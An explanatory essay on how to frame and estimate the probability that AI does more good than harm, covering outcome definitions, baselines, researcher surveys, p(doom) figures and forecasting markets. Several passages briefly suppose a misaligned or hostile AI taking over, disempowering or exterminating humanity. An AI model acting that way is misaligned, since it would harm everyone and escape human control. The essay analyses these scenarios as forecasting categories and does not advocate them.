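# Will AI do more good than harm, and what if it falls short of expectations? How to estimate the probability of a good outcome

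## The question, and what counts as a good outcome

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers broadly to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. People who discuss its future tend to ask whether it will do more good than harm, and many answer with a percentage. Someone might say there is perhaps a 75 percent chance that AI will turn out well. A listener might then ask what the probability would be if AI disappoints, for example because the systems stop improving or never earn back what investors spent on them.

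The listener's question has no single answer, because the speaker may have meant several things by "turn out well." If it meant that AI cures diseases and makes most people richer, disappointing AI would make the probability much lower than 75 percent. If it meant that AI causes no disaster, disappointment probably raises the probability, since a weaker technology can do less damage. If it meant that the world of 2050 will be better than the world now, the answer depends largely on things other than AI. Much of the work of estimating such a probability, or checking someone else's, is therefore deciding which outcome it refers to before doing any forecasting.

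### Probability as degree of belief

A 75 percent chance that AI ends well is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given the evidence they have, because nobody can rerun history and count the good outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way of making this exact, using bets. A person's degree of belief in an event is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a belief of 75 percent corresponds to a price of 75 pence. The prices also have to be consistent. A person who pays 75 pence for a ticket on "good" and 40 pence for a ticket on "not good" loses 15 pence whatever happens, because they have spent £1.15 and exactly one of the tickets will pay £1.

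Bets are an awkward model for this subject because nobody can enjoy the winnings from a bet on the end of the world. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, without having them place the bet. A person may also have a range of acceptable prices, or refuse to name one at all. An estimate such as "somewhere between 60 and 85 percent" is therefore legitimate, and often more honest than "75 percent".

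A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The listener was asking for P(good | underdelivery), the probability of a good outcome given underdelivery, where underdelivery means that AI's effects fall well short of what its developers and investors expected by a stated date. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. AI underdelivers in 30 of them, and 15 of those are good. It meets expectations in the other 70, and 60 of those are good. The overall probability of a good outcome is then 75 percent, but the probability given underdelivery is 15 out of 30, or 50 percent. The overall probability doesn't determine the conditional one, so a speaker who has only thought about the overall figure may have no answer ready.

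Published forecasts are usually medians. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five forecasters say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent, but the average is 15.6 percent because one very worried forecaster raises it.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 units of welfare and a 10 percent chance of losing 200. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the prospect is bad even though a good outcome is very likely. For the same reason, a person can think a good outcome is very likely and still have a worrying p(doom), the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.

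### Five worlds

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak described five worlds that AI might lead to, but did not assign them probabilities. They took the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that correspond to possible answers to an open problem in the theory of computation.

In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. AI still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, but people come to see it much as they see nuclear power, as a technology whose promise went mostly unrealised. This could happen for political reasons. AI could also prove too expensive, if the data and computation it needs grow so fast with performance and reliability that humans remain the better choice for most jobs. AI's impact on society is then "limited for both good and bad". Under a definition on the forum LessWrong, its overall effect is smaller than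 that of the industrial or the computer revolution.

In Futurama, AI does bring a revolution of that size. AI systems do many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, people continue to use them as tools, and human negligence or malice causes most of the harm. On the whole, humanity gains a lot through less poverty and wider access to food, healthcare and education. AI-Dystopia rests on similar technical assumptions but turns out much worse. Governments and companies watch people far more closely, a tiny elite grows rich while many others lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse an order.

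The remaining two worlds suppose that AI improves itself without needing human data or hardware, until it resembles an alien civilisation. In Singularia it treats humans as a benevolent god might and gives them unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse it is hostile or merely indifferent, and humanity dies out. (The name comes from an old thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.)

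The map usefully separates how far AI advances from how good the outcome is. Futurama and AI-Dystopia involve much the same technology, and forecasters have given them similar odds. The 245 people who answered Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) together put Futurama at 29.9 percent and AI-Dystopia at 26.3 percent.

Some readers complained mainly that the scheme sorts futures by result and leaves out what produces the result, so it gives a forecaster nothing to look for in advance. Two histories that differ in one decision by one person might also end in different worlds, so the categories are probably less far apart than the extreme examples suggest. The scheme still works as a vocabulary for outcomes, but the complaint seems right about forecasting. Someone who learned exactly how capable AI will be in 2040 still wouldn't know whether to expect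 Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

The other problem is mixed cases, which Aaronson and Barak largely acknowledge. They describe extremes, and they think the real future may be a mixture and that humanity could move from one world to another. They also allow that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, just as people now disagree about whether modern industrial society is a triumph over poverty or a source of inequality. A commenter on the post said the list lacked a civilisation that changes fast in ways so mixed that whether the result is good becomes a matter of opinion. The physicist John Preskill asked where to put a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of being a cyborg.

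Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that a deep enough understanding of nature can always be used for both benefit and harm, because people who can control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse. In his example, designing viruses for better gene therapies requires knowing how a virus evades the immune system, and so does designing one that would cause a worse pandemic. If he is right, few futures will have the benefits of powerful AI without the dangers, so a definition of "good" has to let us judge futures that contain plenty of both.

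### Three targets

People usually mean one of three things by a good outcome, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

The easiest definition of a good outcome is that no global catastrophe happens. The standard wording comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a global catastrophe as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. With today's population, that is over 800 million deaths. Unlike most of the alternatives, this definition is clear and anyone could check afterwards whether it was met.

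Small changes in the wording of this target greatly affect people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 forecasters and specialists worked through their disagreements about AI. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The organisers also asked how likely it was that more than 60 percent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median answers were 32 percent for the worried group and 1 percent for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was about eight times higher on this question, though none of them had changed their mind about AI. Anyone who compares two people's p(doom) without comparing their definitions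 risks mistaking a difference in wording for a disagreement about AI.

A future can also pass the test and still be dreadful, because an existential catastrophe need not kill a tenth of the population. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, says that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a catastrophe. A totalitarian world government that nobody ever escapes would count as one. So would a future in which a misaligned AI takes over and keeps some humans alive, as humans keep giant pandas.

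The middle target is a future that is better on balance, where the gains outweigh the losses. This is probably closest to what the speaker who gave the 75 percent figure had in mind, and surveys often frame the question this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, panelists judged whether AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. This target is also the vaguest, because it requires weighing different kinds of gains and losses against each other. Most of the choices discussed below are meant to make that possible.

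The hardest standard to meet is an extremely good outcome, with very large gains such as rapid growth in human flourishing. People who talk about AI ending disease or poverty usually mean this kind of outcome.

Here is how the five worlds fare against the three targets:

| World | No global catastrophe | Better on balance than without further AI | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Met, as far as AI is concerned | Close to neutral, either way | No |
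| Futurama | Met | Yes | Depends where one draws the line |
| AI-Dystopia | Probably met | No | No |
| Singularia | Met | Yes | Yes |
| Paperclipalypse | Missed | No | No |

Four of the five worlds, including AI-Dystopia, can count as good under the easiest target, but perhaps only one does under the hardest. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every world and still put the chance that AI goes well at 90 percent and 20 percent, because they use different targets.

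### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) draws a related distinction between surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would leave the future with roughly zero value. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best future it could feasibly reach. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as approximately the product of the two.

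MacAskill gives an example, with numbers close to his own views, in which civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect to reach 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, for a gain of 20 percent × 10 percent, or 2 percent of the maximum. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would gain 80 percent × 90 percent, or 72 percent of the maximum, which is 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising the value of survival from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

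MacAskill's 10 percent is a share of value, not a probability, and it doesn't imply that life after survival would be poor. He thinks the future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what is possible. A person can therefore accept his numbers and also think it nearly certain that a surviving world will be better than today's. Surviving, in his sense, also differs from avoiding a catastrophe as LEAP defines it. Humanity could survive a LEAP catastrophe, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of all people and is followed by full recovery. It could also fail to survive in MacAskill's sense without a LEAP catastrophe, if AI took over permanently but killed no one.

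The figure of 10 percent is open to dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, partly because any sufficiently good civilisation might drift toward the best path over time. If so, most of the value lies in surviving, and we should simply maximise the chance of what he calls an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. There is some common-sense support for this view. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace on a restored Earth, and grants that by ordinary intuition it already has a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. Hardly anyone would gamble it away for a 1 in 1,000 chance of something even better.

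The reply is that power over the future could end up with people who never learn what is good, or who learn it and don't care, and that nothing forces such a society toward either extreme. Forethought adds a hypothetical case in which aiming only to prevent extinction does damage. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarianism would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. Expected value would then be 95 percent of the original, compared with 99 percent without the government. This argument looks sound whatever one thinks of the 10 percent figure, and it is enough to show that the probability of avoiding catastrophe can't be used as the probability of a good future.

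### Compared with what

Calling an outcome "better" requires a baseline. The two natural baselines are the world today and the world as it would be if AI stopped developing and spreading at some stated date and everything else carried on.

People can hold opposite views on the two baselines without contradicting themselves, because AI can help in a world that other things are making worse. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. On balance, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade, yet 63 percent expected the world to be worse off in 2036 than it is now. These shares add up to 119 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent held both opinions. Over 40 percent expected another world war within the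 decade.

The choice of baseline matters most when AI disappoints. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI has no further effect on anything. Compared with a world without further AI, the outcome is neither good nor bad, because the two worlds are the same. It could still be good or bad compared with today, but AI would not be the cause. People in 2050 would be better off than now if medicine and economic growth carried on as before, and worse off if a great war broke out.

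A definition of "good" also has to settle how to count a tie, where AI fizzles completely and the world is neither better nor worse than it would have been without further AI. Suppose someone gives this a probability of 10 percent. Those ten points count against a good outcome if "good" means better than without further AI, but in favour if it means no worse. The first reading seems more natural, since few people would call a non-event a good outcome, but anyone giving an estimate has to say which they mean. In practice a fizzle would rarely be complete. Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario still includes changes to some jobs and some gains in productivity, and even small effects can be good or bad overall.

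The right baseline depends on the purpose. Anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to know what difference it makes, so they should compare the outcome with a world without further AI. Nobody will ever observe that world, so the answer will always rest partly on argument. A comparison with today suits someone wondering whether their children will live well, and they can eventually check it.

The catastrophe target sets a fixed threshold, so it needs no such baseline, but forecasters have to state which causes count. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert in the LEAP survey put the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent, and of one from any cause at 15 percent.

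### By when, for whom, and by what measure

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the LEAP panel puts the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. In the LEAP survey, rapid progress means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The chance of having avoided catastrophe by each date is therefore 99, 95 and 90 percent, and it can only fall as the date gets later.

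The verdict on whether a technology is better on balance can change over time, in either direction. Nielsen points to asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases called CFCs, whose inventors all meant to help. Critics were largely ignored at first because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to contest, and millions of people later suffered. An early verdict on leaded petrol would have been favourable. A technology could also cause job losses in its first decade and make medicine cheaper in its third.

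The next choice is whose welfare counts, because the answer for the United States may differ from the answer for the world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects rapid progress to lift growth in advanced economies in 2050 to 5 percent a year, from about 2 percent over the past two decades. For emerging and developing economies, the forecast stays close to 6 percent, roughly their pace in the 2000s. An average across countries could hide much of this difference, and an average across people could hide differences within a country.

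Some people would also count the welfare of beings other than humans. Isaac Grosof, commenting on the five worlds, wrote that he felt no special tie to his own species, and that what matters is whether beings of some kind go on to lead interesting and joyous lives. On that view, a future without people might still be Singularia. Forethought's common-sense utopia requires that animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. A future of contented humans served by suffering machines would be terrible by that standard, even though it would be good if only humans counted. Most survey questions cover only humans, so a forecaster who counts other minds can't use the figures as they are.

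Whether an outcome counts as good also depends on the measure. Forecasters don't expect income, health, freedom and people's reported satisfaction with their lives to rise together, though people often talk as if they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the pace of AI progress makes a large difference to experts' forecasts for health but hardly any to those for satisfaction. The experts expect American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of AI.

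Freedom may even decline while other outcomes improve. The experts saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, under rapid AI progress, two of today's eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040. AI may also strengthen some of people's abilities and weaken others. In the LEAP wave that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in spring 2026, 72.7 percent of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, while 68.4 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

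There is no neutral way to weigh ten years of life against political freedom. A forecaster can pick one measure and say so, which is simple but leaves out a lot, or weigh several together and accept that someone with different weights will get a different number from the same forecasts. Weighing several is closer to what people mean by "on balance", and it at least requires the forecaster to say how much loss of freedom they would accept for a given gain in health.

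### A well-posed question

A question about AI's outcome is well defined when it specifies every bracketed term in this sentence: given [condition], what is the probability that, by [date], [target] holds for [whom], by [measure], compared with [baseline]? Without the condition, the question is about the overall probability. The three targets below use AI falling short of expectations by the end of 2030 as the condition and 2050 as the date.

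- No global catastrophe: given that AI underdelivers by the end of 2030, what is the probability that no AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of the people alive worldwide within any five-year period before the end of 2050?
- Better on balance: given that AI underdelivers by the end of 2030, what is the probability that people worldwide are better off in 2050, weighing income, health, freedom and reported satisfaction together, than they would have been without further AI?
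- Extremely good: given that AI underdelivers by the end of 2030, what is the probability that by 2050 people worldwide have made very large gains on those same four measures, taken together, over what they would have had without further AI?

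## Published estimates and how to read them

Almost no published estimate is for a question as fully specified as the three above. Pollsters mostly ask people whether they expect AI to do good, which gives the share of people who expect this rather than a probability. Researchers who ask for probabilities mostly ask only about catastrophe. The closest match comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has asked AI researchers how they divide their probability between good and bad outcomes.

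### How AI researchers divide their probability

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. The question about outcomes, as worded in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), asks participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. They then assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, extinction). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

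The table below compares three sets of answers. The 2016 medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2022 averages from AI Impacts. The 2019 medians come from a separate survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016, median | 2019, median | 2022, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 26% |
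| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Total | 80% | 75% | 99% |

Only the averages work as a set of probabilities. Each person's five answers add up to 100 percent, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The medians don't have to, because the person in the middle on one outcome is usually not the person in the middle on the next. It would be a mistake to add the 2016 medians for the two good outcomes and get 45 percent. It would also be a mistake to read the table from left to right as a trend, because it mixes averages and medians, which can differ a lot. In 2022, for example, the average for an extremely good outcome was 24 percent and the median was 10 percent.

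The 2022 averages were 50 percent for the two good outcomes, 31 percent for the two bad ones and 18 percent for neutral. Among published figures from a large group of experts, the 50 percent is about the closest to a probability that advanced AI turns out well on balance. But the researchers answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

The 50 percent is also an estimate of P(good | HLMI), not of the overall probability of a good outcome. Participants had to assume that HLMI will eventually exist, even if they expected AI to stall for decades, so their answers leave out every future in which AI disappoints by never getting that far. To turn the figure into an overall probability, you also need to estimate how likely HLMI is and how things would go without it.

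AI Impacts repeated the question in October 2023 with 2,778 people, up from 738. Grace and colleagues report that the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent. About 64 percent of respondents gave a probability above zero to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome.

### A share of people is not a probability

The 2023 result most relevant to good outcomes is that 68 percent of participants thought them more likely than bad ones. This does not mean that AI has a 68 percent chance of going well. Suppose that 68 of 100 researchers each give good outcomes 45 percent, bad ones 30 percent and neutral ones the rest, while the other 32 give good outcomes 30 percent and bad ones 50 percent. Then 68 percent of them think good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but their average probability of a good outcome is only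 about 40 percent. With other invented numbers, the average could be well above 68 percent. The share doesn't measure how much more likely each person thinks good outcomes are. In the real survey, 48 percent of the optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

The most recent large result on the balance of good and harm has the same limitation. In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In response, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive impact. An expert who leans only slightly toward predicting a positive impact counts the same as one who is certain of it.

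The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a similar question in a survey published in 2025. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 56 percent of Pew's AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, but only 17 percent of American adults did. The two organisations' experts nearly agree, but their figures for the public differ by 25 points. Differences in samples, dates and answer options may explain some of that gap. People can also give a neutral answer or say they don't know, so a low share of positive answers doesn't mean that everyone else is negative.

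Polls of the public can look contradictory for a similar reason. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, while 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services at 59 percent in 2025, up from 55 percent in 2024. A person can hold all of these opinions at once, because a useful chatbot today is no evidence about extinction later. Nobody knows what probability each respondent meant by "somewhat likely", so the 53 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance of destruction.

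Smaller surveys of researchers also mostly lean positive. In 2023, 72 percent of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI will end up, and 17 percent were pessimistic. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a month of public warnings from people inside the AI companies. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 percent expected a fairly or very good long-term effect on humanity, against 29.1 percent who expected a somewhat or extremely negative one. The difference between the two surveys is weak evidence that optimism fell, because the second had only 103 respondents and the two recruited people differently and asked different questions.

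Professional forecasters have also confused shares with probabilities. Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict how their fellow panelists will judge the situation later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented one such result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This share can differ widely from the probability of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid, would answer 23 percent while thinking rapid progress impossible.

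### Extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It asked again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake.

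The average answer was 18.3 percent and the median 10 percent. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, reports that a quarter of researchers said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more.

The median had doubled from 5 percent in 2023, but the average had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People prefer round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5 or 10 percent, depending on whether more than half of respondents answer 10 percent or higher. That share was 47 percent on this question in 2023 and 51 percent across all three versions of the question in 2024. A shift of a few percentage points in that share could have doubled the median.

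Other groups have given very different answers to similar questions. The 2022 figures in the next table, which Grace and colleagues cite, come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The audience figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event.

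| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 general existential risk experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
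| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | before the event | Almost the same as the AI researchers | about 50% |

The rows cover different outcomes, which accounts for some of the spread. Permanent disempowerment is broader than extinction, so it should get a higher probability. The question to the 59 safety leaders didn't mention AI, and at least one of them was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Subtracting that person's total from 100 percent would therefore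 misstate their estimate of the chance of a good future.

Who is surveyed probably matters more. The February survey's organisers invited people to a gathering about existential risk, and most people who think the risk is negligible don't work on it. The respondents' estimates still ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on AI risk, and its median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers on nearly the same question. The paper also mentions the two-year gap between the surveys and small changes in wording.

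Large surveys of researchers have a milder version of this problem, because most of the people they invite don't answer. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* to a forum, one reader objected that only 15 percent had responded and that unworried researchers may not have bothered. Another reader, commenting on a post by AI Impacts, estimated the possible effect. About 40 percent of participants had put at least 10 percent on extinction or something similar. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 20 percent. The reader thought such a large effect was implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. AI Impacts also usually paid participants, and it found that most groups it could compare had responded at similar rates.

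The bias may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of researchers may overrepresent those who are optimistic about their field's potential. The December 2024 sample probably includes too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. It is unclear which way the corrected figure would move. But the survey still has some value despite non-response, since even halving the share of worried researchers would leave a large minority.

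### How the wording moves the answer

The average answers in the 2023 survey look inconsistent in a way that the medians don't show. When participants divided 100 percent among five outcomes, they gave an extremely bad outcome an average of 9 percent. When a random subset considered extinction or disempowerment by itself, the average was 16.2 percent. Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so it should not be the more likely of the two. Participants answered the first question on the assumption that HLMI arrives, but that should raise the 9 percent if anything. A plausible explanation is that seeing five outcomes reminds people of the other possibilities, while a question about extinction alone makes them focus on it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by pointing out that four different wordings all gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. That makes the median answer fairly solid, but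 anyone who quotes the average should say which question it came from.

Wording has larger effects on answers about dates. In 2023, some participants were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and they put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of HLMI by certain fixed years, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task also changes the date. In the December 2024 survey, the 50 percent date was 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and nobody has fully explained why they aren't.

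Studies also differ in what they count as "catastrophic." In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over the years 2025 to 2030. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. A catastrophic outcome could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which can happen without anyone dying. LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe is much higher, at about 800 million deaths. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the study to a single 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm and presented it as a less alarming figure, right after an estimate of human extinction. Readers could easily mistake the two numbers for competing estimates of the same outcome.

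### Numbers from named people

Estimates from well-known individuals usually reach the public through interviews and posts, and reporters easily omit or change the outcome or the date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times reported this accurately in the body of *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but the summary at the top attributed his estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gave the period as "this decade", which moved the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

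Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC the same month that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." This is a much weaker claim than a forecast of 10 percent, because he was accepting a figure that others had put forward and acknowledging how weak its basis was.

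Higher figures come from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its interviewees, whom it found through its own contacts, are not representative. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but not of how many.

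Company leaders tend to give figures in the same range, but they describe the outcomes only loosely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which might include extinction, a war or a lasting dictatorship. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said in February 2025 that there was a roughly 20 percent chance of annihilation and an 80 percent chance of a good outcome.

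Some prominent people give no number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for over two decades, argues with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They are close to certain of this, but only if someone builds such a system, so their claim implies very little about a world where AI disappoints and nobody does. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's survival was "complete B.S."

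The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found the same three attitudes when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk between 60 and 80 percent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

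### One minus p(doom)

Musk's two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for a future that is neither annihilation nor good. People often ignore this possibility in other estimates too, reading a p(doom) of 10 percent as a 90 percent chance that AI turns out well.

The 2022 survey shows how large the error can be. Its participants gave an extremely bad outcome a 14 percent chance on average. Subtracting this from 100 gives 86 percent, but they gave good outcomes 50 percent. The other 36 points or so went to outcomes that were neutral, or bad but not extremely bad. Subtraction gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which is the easiest target. This is only an upper limit on the probability of a future that is better on balance, and an even less informative limit for an extremely good outcome.

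A commenter on Hanania's article argued that much of the probability not assigned to doom belongs to futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and that an AI capable of curing all diseases would also be much more capable of killing everyone. If that is right, a low p(doom) may partly reflect an expectation that AI will underdeliver. Someone who raised their estimate of AI's capabilities would then have to raise their probabilities for both an extremely good outcome and a terrible one.

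The same commenter noticed that optimistic forecasts may also assume a policy response. A forecaster might think that AI would be very dangerous if nobody restrained it, but give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to restrain it. Citing that number as a reason not to regulate would then undermine the forecast, since it assumes regulation. Most surveys don't ask what policies people are assuming, so readers can't tell whether someone with a low estimate thinks AI is already safe or expects others to make it safe.

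### Prices on the five worlds

A forecast that covers good, bad and disappointing futures together avoids the subtraction problem. Three online questions use Aaronson and Barak's five worlds for this. Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, gave Singularia 18.3 percent in October 2025 in addition to the figures for Futurama and AI-Dystopia above, which leaves about 25 percent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. On Manifold people trade with play money, and the price of an outcome serves as the crowd's probability. Two Manifold markets offer the same five options, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* and Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

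| World | *Which AI future will we get?*, May 2025 | *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 30% | 7% |

Futurama and Singularia are the two worlds in which AI clearly leaves people better off. Their combined probability is about 48 percent on Metaculus, 55 percent in the older Manifold prices and 74 percent in the later ones. The chance of extinction falls from 30 to 7 percent between the two Manifold markets. Some traders may have changed their minds during those seven months, but no obvious news from 2025 justifies cutting the risk by three quarters.

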